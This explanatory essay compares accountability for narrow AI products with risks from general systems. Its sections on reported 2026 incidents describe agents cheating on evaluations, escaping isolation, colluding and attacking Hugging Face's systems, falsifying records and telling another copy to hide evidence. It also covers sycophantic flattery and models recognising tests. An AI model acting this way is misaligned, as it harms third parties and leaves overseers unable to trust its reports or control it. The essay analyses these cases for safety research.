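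The proposal has apparently not been finalized. Public comments closed on 31 July, and *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*, a law firm's regular roundup, lists no final version. Even a final statement would not have the force of law, but it would show how the FTC intends to enforce the Act.

### Advance duties in the European Union

The FTC usually acts after a company has made its claims and customers have paid. The European Union's AI Act gives sellers of "high-risk" systems duties to meet before the sale. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A provider must manage risks, check that its data suit the system's purpose, and keep technical documentation. The instructions for use must include the system's accuracy and how the provider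 measured it. The provider must also keep monitoring the system after the sale.

These duties do not apply yet. The first were due in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The rules for listed uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

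An advance duty has a clear advantage when a mistake can cause serious harm, because the seller has to produce documents that a buyer can check before anyone relies on the system. The American approach leaves honest sellers alone and can be used against any false claim, but the penalty for a first offence may be too small to deter others. Since the Supreme Court's ruling, the FTC often can't obtain money for a simple deceptive claim unless the company also broke a more specific rule, such as the one on telemarketing. Evolv and Workado paid nothing, so a seller concerned only with money might reasonably decide that testing would cost more than getting caught.

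The Act also has gaps. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own compliance without an outside examiner, so a provider could report in good faith a figure as flattering as the 0.87 for Epic's first sepsis model. The list does not name weapons scanners, so the high-risk duties would probably not have applied to Evolv Express in schools. Some American law also sets requirements in advance. Colorado's law on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers both developers and the organisations that use their systems. The state published draft rules in October 2026.

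### Terms a buyer can put in the contract

A buyer does not have to wait for either kind of law. Under many standard contracts, the written agreement replaces everything said earlier, so advertising claims often no longer bind the seller once the parties sign. The buyer should therefore write any claim it relies on into the contract. The table gives invented terms for a school buying a weapons scanner.

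| Term | What the contract could say |
|---|---|
| Defined measure | At the setting the school will use, the scanner detects at least 90% of the agreed test knives and alerts on at most 10% of students without a weapon |
| Local test | The contract becomes binding only after the scanner passes a test at the school |
| Access to data | The school gets a record of every alert and setting, and may share it with independent researchers |
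| Notice of changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of changes to the software or settings, and the school may repeat the test |
| Right to leave | The school may cancel and owe no further fees if the scanner fails a test or the vendor cannot produce evidence for its claims |

The most important words are "at the setting the school will use". If the vendor is allowed to test detection at a high setting and false alarms at a low one, the scanner can pass both tests and still fail in practice.

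The local test can be small. If staff carry knives through the scanner 30 times and it detects all of them, the school can be about 95% confident that the scanner detects more than 90%, because a scanner with exactly that rate would get 30 out of 30 only 4% of the time. If it misses one, the school needs 46 attempts in total for the same confidence. Staff should vary the knives, the bags and where they carry them, since 30 attempts with one knife in one pocket are closer to a single test. To measure false alarms, the school can count alerts over ten ordinary mornings. A school district in Madera, California, ran a similar test in which law enforcement officers carried many kinds of weapons through Evolv's scanners. The district found that small knives could get through on the lighter settings, and it kept the system knowing this.

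For a sepsis model, the measure could be the share of alerts that are correct at 60% sensitivity, counting only alerts raised before doctors ordered treatment. The local test would be a silent run. Notice of changes matters more for software like this because a vendor can replace the model overnight without ward staff noticing.

### Whether these demands favour large vendors

Much of the cost of producing evidence for a product's claims is the same no matter how many customers the vendor has. A $60,000 validation study costs $300 per customer for a company with 200 customers and $20,000 per customer for one with three. A large vendor also has lawyers to handle documentation. If every buyer demands published studies, a small company with a better product may never make its first sale, and buyers could end up with fewer and worse choices.

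The burden on small companies is a strong objection to fixed paperwork requirements, and lawmakers have partly accepted it. The EU's AI Act sets lower maximum fines for small companies and allows them simpler documentation. The FTC considers the cost of evidence when it decides whether a company had a reasonable basis for a claim. A small company still can't advertise a figure it has no support for, but it can make a more modest claim at no cost.

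Local tests, by contrast, can help a small vendor. A hospital that knows only vendors' reputations will probably buy from the company that already supplies its records software. If it runs two products silently on the same patients, it can discover that the unknown one is better. The buyer can pay for the test and scale it to the size of the contract, and neighbouring hospitals or school districts can share the cost and the results.

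A single school district lacks the bargaining power to easily make a dominant supplier accept a right to cancel. Small vendors are more willing to accept one, but a cancelled contract could bankrupt them. Buyers could ease both problems by negotiating as a group and starting with a short paid pilot, which risks less of a small vendor's income than a long contract that might end suddenly.

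## Wrong objectives in narrow and general systems compared

A school can learn a lot about a weapons scanner by carrying test knives through it, because the scanner works the same way during a test as it does in normal use. We can no longer safely assume this about general systems. In 2026, agents built on large language models violated the rules of tests of their abilities, and in one case broke into another company's computers while doing so. The incidents revived an older argument about how much we can learn from the faults of narrow systems about a far more capable system with a wrong objective.

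### The feared sequence

The fear is that people will give a capable system an objective that omits something important. The system would then find a way to score well at the expense of whatever they omitted, and it would resist correction because correction would lower its score.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that none of this requires a conscious or hostile machine. More resources and continued operation help with almost any task, so a system that plans ahead may act to secure them whatever its objective. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI will not necessarily seek power or resist intervention.

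A hypothetical clinic illustrates the first two parts. Its doctors have 100 hours a week to split between procedures and consultations, and patients need both. Suppose the value of the clinic's work is $P(100-P)$, where $P$ is the number of hours spent on procedures. The scheduling system's objective is to maximise $P$ alone.

| Hours the system can move | Procedures | Consultations | Value of the clinic's work |
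|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 2,100 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 70 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The objective is equally wrong however many hours the system can move. A system that can move 20 hours improves the clinic, so the clinic would have approved it after a careful pilot, while one that can move 70 hours eliminates consultations. At 50 hours the clinic gets a warning, provided that someone measures consultations and can still take back control of the timetable. Much of the disagreement about general systems is about whether such a warning will come and whether people will be able to act on it.

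Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, analysed 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the users' first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. In the paper's running example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

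The researchers then built 64 software and research tasks in which the agent could discover the missing requirements from the project's files. Eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with a partial instruction than with a full one. The drop is large partly because the partial instructions cover at most two of five requirements, and only work that meets all five counts as a success. An agent with an independent 80% chance of meeting each requirement would succeed on only about a third of the tasks. Still, one would expect a careful human programmer to look at the payment records.

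### Specification gaming

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, turned general fears about AI into problems researchers could work on. In one example, a cleaning robot whose objective is to see no mess can succeed by switching off its camera. If the robot's objective is only to move a box across a room, it may knock over a vase in the way, because the objective gives the vase no value.

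OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points, instead of heading for the finish line, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. For example, if a two-minute race passes 20 targets worth 100 points each, racing would earn 2,000 points. A boat that stayed in one place and hit three reappearing targets every ten seconds would earn 3,600 in the same time, so an agent that learns to maximize its score would circle.

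The boat is a particularly clear case of specification gaming because anyone watching could see that it was not racing. The damage was also confined to a game. A chatbot or coding agent can exploit its objective in ways that are much harder to spot, since its output may look like good work.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Sometimes a system learns the wrong goal even though its objective is right, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past the coin to the end. The researchers had rewarded the behaviour they wanted, but in the training levels the agent could earn the same reward by simply going right.

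A tester can tell the two faults apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the original objective. A high score means the objective was wrong, as with the circling boat. The agent that misses the coin scores nothing, so its objective was fine but its training levels were too uniform. OpenAI could have fixed the boat's behaviour by rewarding progress along the course, but no change to the coin agent's reward would have helped as much as moving the coin around during training.

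Narrow systems can be trained on the wrong label, or can match a sensible label through a shortcut. A model for a care-management programme was trained to predict cost, which was the wrong label however well the model learned it. Some COVID-19 models had a sensible label, but the healthy patients in their data were children, so the models could match the label by telling adults from children.

### The GPT-4o update

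In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, developers rate a model's answers using several reward signals and adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

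The mechanism resembles the weights in a social media feed. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and quality has weight $1-w$, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.9(1-w) + 0.5w,$$

which means $w$ is above about 0.43. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest change in weights can reverse which answer the training favours. OpenAI did not have to want flattery for this to happen.

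OpenAI's tests before the launch did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' reactions. The user trial measured approval, as the new reward signal had, so it was a poor test of whether the model was seeking approval too much. Checking a cost model's predictions against actual costs has the same weakness.

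OpenAI completed the launch on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to correct the problem, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It has since said it will block a launch over such problems even when its metrics look good.

### How cheating changes a measurement

A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated often enough to make its abilities hard to measure. The research organisation METR (2026) tested it on software tasks to estimate its "50% time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

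| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, depending on how the tester counts cheating. For example, if a model solves four of ten long tasks, cheats on four and fails two, its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the tester discards the four cheating attempts. Discarding cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

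METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it. Counting it as success measures how often the model can get a passing mark, which is little use to someone who needs working software. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so the cheating rate is not a fixed property of the model.

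METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR judged that the attack was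 mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

The test's designers had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks, so those agents had no honest way to pass. The agents also worked hard to get past a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built. So they were acting on a mistaken idea of the score OpenAI had programmed, rather than simply maximising it.

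This makes it harder to tell which fault the agents had. OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. If earlier training had given high scores to agents that cheated without detection, the training objective was at fault, as with the boat. If training had never rewarded cheating, the agents had learned to pursue a passing mark instead of learning to do the task, as with the coin. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. The answer would help OpenAI decide whether to focus on better scorers or more varied training.

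Some critics thought the first reports were exaggerated. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, the computer scientist John Thickstun argued that OpenAI stresses the danger of its products to show investors how powerful they are. OpenAI may well have had that motive, but METR's later report makes the incident itself hard to dismiss. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

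### What keeps a bad objective in place

The care-management algorithm, a feed ranker and the agents in the Hugging Face incident all had a proxy objective instead of the intended one. They differ in who exploited the proxy and in what made it hard to change.

| | Health-cost algorithm | Feed ranker | Hugging Face agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the proxy | The vendor, in an industry that wanted cost forecasts | Managers and engineers at the platform | The people who designed the test and its scorer |
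| Who or what exploits it | Nobody; the model reproduces unequal access to care | Publishers, political parties and advertisers | The agents themselves |
| Whether the fault shows in the data | Only in health records, not in costs | Partly, in surveys and experiments but not in engagement | In records of the agents' actions, if these are complete and someone reads them |
| What keeps it in place | Contracts and industry standards based on cost | Advertising income, competition and harms that are hard to trace | Reliance on automated scoring, and possibly concealment by the agents |
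| How people can correct it | Train on a better label | Change the weights and check them against surveys | Stop the agents, repair the tasks and scorer, limit access and retrain |

In the narrow cases, institutions resisted correcting the bad objective. Changing the care-management model's label or a feed's weights was technically easy, and the software did nothing to prevent it, but the industry wanted cost forecasts and Facebook was reluctant to lose interactions.

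METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, though always on a small scale. Its June evaluation also mentions incidents reported by OpenAI in which a model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Hiding that a rule was broken is less serious than stopping people from changing the objective, which is the last part of the feared sequence. But the difference matters less if the people in charge rely on those records to decide whether anything needs changing. The agents in July were trying to mislead a scorer, but the same falsified record could also have misled a human reader.

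Institutions still matter a great deal in the agents' case. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and connected supposedly isolated agents to shared infrastructure, both decisions that people made and can reverse.

### Russell and Christian: the same problem at an early stage

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the writer Brian Christian treat failures in narrow systems as early instances of a problem that a more capable system would have. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell criticises giving a machine a fixed objective to optimise. He argues that feeds built to maximise clicks made their users more predictable. Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) covers biased risk scores and game-playing agents as parts of one subject.

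The position is strongest on the first part of the feared sequence. The makers of the care-management tool, the GPT-4o update and the boat all chose a measure that left something out, and each system did well on its measure. In the 2026 incidents, agents pursued a passing mark to the detriment of the task and an outside company. The general pattern would not have surprised someone who had studied the boat.

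The position is weaker on the other two parts. The care-management model did not search for ways to raise its score after training, and it could not act on anything outside the hospital's software. Feeds are a closer match, but publishers and politicians did most of the deliberate exploitation. The experiments on feeds also found smaller changes in users than Russell's argument suggests. Narrow failures show that people often choose bad objectives, but they are much weaker evidence of how a system will behave once it can plan around its overseers.

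Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. Liu and colleagues tested something similar on a small scale. Models told to treat an instruction as evidence and to investigate the project scored 16 to 34 points higher than when they carried out the instruction literally, but lower than when they had a full specification. The idea therefore seems useful for today's agents, but adding an instruction to a prompt is a much smaller change than redesigning the basic system, as Russell proposes.

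### Bostrom and Yampolskiy: weak systems are a poor guide

The philosopher Nick Bostrom finds good behaviour much less reassuring. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak, because cooperation serves its goals, and stops when it is strong enough to succeed without it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has collected failures of narrow systems and expects them to become more serious. He argues that people can recover from such failures but might not be able to recover from even one failure of a superintelligent system, so a history of small, survivable accidents is not much reassurance either.

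Good behaviour on a test may not be evidence of a sound objective if the system can recognise the test. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden tendency to cheat, and these models pass a behaviour test 20% of the time, while other models pass 95% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability of a hidden tendency from 10% to about 2%. If the cheating models recognise the test and also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the probability at 10%.

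METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives this argument some practical support. METR found that the model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR is reassured that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since training could have taught them to avoid detection.

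Researchers risk counting every result against a model if they treat visible cheating as evidence that it is dangerous and the absence of visible cheating as evidence that it is hiding it. METR partly avoids this problem by specifying that deep access to a developer's internal systems would help. An investigator with that access could check, for example, whether cheating declined because the developer repaired its scorers or because it penalised agents for writing about cheating in their reasoning.

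The claim that small failures are uninformative is less convincing. OpenAI learned from the July attack that its isolation did not work, that some of its tasks were impossible and that agents might falsify their records. It can act on all of this before it builds a stronger system. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot but added that it might be the last one. Calling it a major warning shot is hard to reconcile with the idea that we can learn little from weak systems. The suggestion that it might be the last is closer to Bostrom's view, but nobody can establish that from a single incident.

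Bostrom also argues that people will have only one chance to manage human-level AI correctly, because such a system would quickly improve itself beyond their first controls. McLean, Read and colleagues (*The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, 2021) found only 16 journal articles on the risks of such systems, eight of them philosophical discussions. They excluded books and conference papers, where much of this research appears, so their count understates the total. The agents of 2026 provide evidence about cheating and concealment that those philosophers lacked, but not evidence of the rapid self-improvement that Bostrom's "one chance" argument depends on.

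### Narayanan and Kapoor: ordinary safety practice

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the methods that made other technologies safer to work for AI too. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and its makers would redesign it. They argue that a system has to do well in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, so one that takes commands too literally will fail early. They regard deception as an engineering problem and would place much of the defence outside the AI system, in measures such as better cybersecurity.

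The essay calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. It also predicts that agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period will be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

The incident in July supports part of this. The agents failed a test before OpenAI had released the unnamed research model that, by OpenAI's account, mainly drove the attack. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, writes in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected the break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of outside defence. Marcus also notes that the system was following instructions and trying to cheat on a test, not setting its own high-level goals. Several of OpenAI's mistakes, such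 as setting impossible tasks and failing to isolate the system fully, are familiar from ordinary engineering.

But the early test was unsafe. The robot in the essay breaks a traffic law and its owner turns it off, whereas the agents spent several days attacking a company that had not agreed to take part. It is also hard to call the agents ineffective when hundreds of them broke into its systems, even if they misunderstood how the scorer worked. Gradual testing protects the public only if the testers contain the system, which gets harder as the system gets better at finding software vulnerabilities.

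*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, September 2026) presents its position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. This is a reasonable starting point because the July attack involved both poorly isolated computers and agents that pursued the wrong objective. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have made the agents do their assigned tasks honestly.

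In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor qualify their optimism by pointing out that market pressure and regulation have worked better for self-driving cars than for social media. A crash is easy to trace to a company, which quickly suffers for it, while researchers still dispute what harm social media feeds do. The attack on Hugging Face was more like a crash, with a known victim and a record of what happened. Harm from a chatbot's flattery can be harder to identify, as it is with feeds. In April 2025, the flattery was obvious enough that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and milder flattery could have influenced many of their decisions without giving anyone a clear reason to complain.

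## Claims and development practice in narrow and general systems compared

A single missed knife would refute the claim that Evolv's scanner detects all weapons, but a claim that a system has general intelligence is much harder to refute. An accuracy figure needs to specify the task it measures, and for a general system that would have to be nearly every task.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match people across most or all mental work. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out that there is no agreed definition. The proposed definitions call for very different tests. The first two in the table come from *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). The third is from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models on unfamiliar games. The fourth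 is from *A Definition of AGI* (2025).

| Definition | What counts as AGI | What a test would need |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public definition | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | A comparison with workers in a great many jobs |
| OpenAI's reported agreement with Microsoft | Systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits | A set of accounts |
| ARC Prize | Acquiring any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | New tasks, and a count of the steps each learner takes |
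| *A Definition of AGI* | Having the mental abilities of a well-educated person | A large collection of narrow tasks |

A company could conceivably earn $100 billion from a system that fails the other three tests. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises work by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who propose five levels of generality instead of a yes-or-no answer, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. Levels make a claim more precise, but someone still has to choose which tasks to include.

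### AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding aim. They describe six traps that they think the idea makes worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word for different goals and don't notice.
- Bad science: vague goals lead to experiments that no result could refute.
- Presumed neutrality: choosing which abilities count as intelligence is a value judgement, but researchers present it as a technical one.
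- Goal lottery: money, fashion or luck decides what researchers pursue, as when they chase top benchmark scores.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions about what it is for.
- Exclusion: the people whom a system will affect, and experts from other fields, have little say in its goals.

Generality debt closely resembles engineering-driven development, except that the maker of a narrow product has to settle its purpose by the time it is advertised, while the maker of a general model can leave the purpose to customers. Those customers may not realise that they must also do the testing. New York City built its MyCity chatbot on outside companies' models to help business owners with local rules. According to *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026), the city tested the chatbot too little on those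 rules, and it wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that if the field kept AGI as a goal, defining it better might avoid some of the traps. But they prefer many specific goals to one large one, and they worry that "intelligence" and "generality" will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. The worry about hype is well founded. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how companies such as OpenAI took up the term "AGI" in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. It is also reasonable to prefer specific goals, but for anyone who wants an overall goal, they suggest benefiting human beings, which is at least as hard to test as AGI.

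### Testing without a stated scope

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a stronger claim about safety. In a 2024 paper, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. Engineers can test a lift designed for eight people by loading it with the weight of twelve. A system advertised for any environment has no normal operating conditions, so its testers cannot devise an equivalent test. On their podcast in December 2025, Bender and Hanna, two prominent critics of the AI industry, dismissed a new paper that defined AGI, calling it an attempt to hide this flaw.

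The usual reply is that testers can sample a wide range of tasks, much as an exam samples a syllabus. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. The team, from Google DeepMind, proposes three steps:

1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty, using tasks that it has not seen in training and that an independent party has checked.
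2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. Report, for each faculty, the share of people whom the system outperforms.

This procedure can refute a claim of generality. A system that outperforms 90% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning is not general by this standard. However, the team admits that several faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition, still lack good tests.

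Sampling is much less useful for establishing safety. Suppose a system does 95% of 400 randomly chosen tasks correctly. Its true success rate is then probably between 93% and 97%, because

$$0.95 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{400}} \approx 0.95 \pm 0.02.$$

Now suppose that 1% of tasks are questions about drug doses, and that the system gets half of those wrong. The sample will contain about four dose questions, and about two of its 20 failures will concern doses, a pattern nobody is likely to notice. The average is correct, but it would badly mislead a hospital. The calculation also assumes that testers can draw at random from a list of everything people might ask, but no such list exists.

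With people, we fill this gap from experience. Someone who can explain a difficult contract can almost certainly count the pages. The abilities of AI systems are more uneven. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to practical work, and they insist that anyone who deploys a system in a particular setting should test it there.

Gebru and Torres are right that no test could certify a system as safe for everything. But a hospital can test a general model on one job, such as summarising patients' notes, without using its output in patient care, and then approve it for that job alone. The approval means little if the system can go beyond the job, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Buyers of agents therefore have to test both the agent's work and the controls that keep it within its approved job.

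### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize published two sets of results on the day the model launched, one for each of two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember and use.

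The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long sessions.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
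| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning off, Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter than at maximum effort on the standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era on the strength of Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. Many people, including The Next Web's own reporters, compared that score with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. In July, OpenAI had complained that the standard harness understated Sol's ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3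 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that do the same two things as the adapter used for Astra's 99.9%. If they would also have tripled the 7.8%, Sol would have scored about 23% against Astra's 99.9%. Astra's improvement is large on either harness, so mixing the two was unnecessary.

Neither harness is the correct one. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models. But a model that loses its reasoning between moves is at a disadvantage to human players, who remember why they made their last move. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its tools. They acknowledge that the result then depends on the harness, which is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A company that quotes a score should name the harness, just as a seller of weapons scanners should name the sensitivity setting.

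OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt calling Astra the best model his organisation had tested. ARC Prize also wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" and pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people do.

### Faulty coding benchmarks

The ARC-AGI-3 scores differed because of the test conditions, but in two widely cited coding benchmarks, many of the tasks were faulty. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro take tasks from the histories of real software projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI published audits of both in 2026, titled *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The table includes some figures calculated from these audits.

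| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Change in the best score | 74.9% to 80.9% in six months | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that one model often failed | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Faulty tasks | 82 | 200 according to AI-assisted review, 249 according to engineers |
| Faulty share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | 27% or 34% |

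OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 Verified tasks it examined. It chose those tasks because a model often failed them, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark.

Some of the faults make models look worse than they are. In one Verified task, the hidden tests require a function name that the instructions never mention, so a good solution that uses another name fails. If no model could honestly pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best models already scored close to that.

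Other faults inflate models' scores. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could recite details of some Verified tasks or their official solutions, a form of data leakage. The top model on SWE-Bench Pro scored 80.3%, which means it passed 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are not faulty, so the model must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Tests that accept incomplete work explain some of these passes, a model could guess an unstated requirement in others, and copying may explain more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

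Careful people had relied on both benchmarks. OpenAI created Verified in 2024 and had three experts check each candidate task. In February 2026 it recommended Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after the second audit. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes Pro as a clearer signal of coding ability. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing evidence against a benchmark it had recommended, especially because it also uses such results in its safety decisions. Hidden tests are a proxy for working software, and these audits show that even a proxy experts designed for this purpose takes a lot of effort to check.

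### Underestimates of progress

Faulty tests and mismatched comparisons do not show that general systems are weak. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected models to still need more actions than people to solve unfamiliar games, but Astra needed fewer than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

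A forecast of a benchmark score can be too low even if the benchmark is poor, so these mistakes don't show that practical ability has grown as quickly as the scores. But a sceptic who trusts a test until models pass it, then finds fault with it, has not made a prediction that could be wrong. Sceptics should say in advance which result would change their minds, just as a development team should say which result would make it stop. *Unsocial Intelligence* adds that critics of AGI may treat their opponents' ideas as more uniform than they are. An argument against one definition of AGI may not apply to another.

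### Warnings as claims

A warning of danger can also go beyond its evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in 0%. A headline saying that AI agents break the rules half the time would misuse the first figure, because most users run agents with safeguards and give them tasks they can finish.

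The second figure is similarly limited as reassurance. It covers only the situations in OpenAI's own test, and a model that stays within its limits there may exceed them elsewhere. Like Pieces' hallucination rate, it also means little without the number of cases tested, since zero failures in 50 independent attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%.

A warning does not need as much proof as an advertisement. It makes sense to leave a building when there is a 5% chance of fire, although 19 times out of 20 there will be none. If a precaution costs $c$ and prevents a harm $H$ that would otherwise happen with probability $p$, it is worth taking when

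$$pH > c.$$

A warning can be justified even if it probably won't come true. It becomes an overclaim when someone presents a small probability as a large one. If the possible harm is the loss of all human life, almost any probability above zero seems to justify almost any precaution, so the argument depends heavily on a number that is very hard to estimate. People who give such warnings can make them easier to judge by naming events that would raise or lower their estimate.

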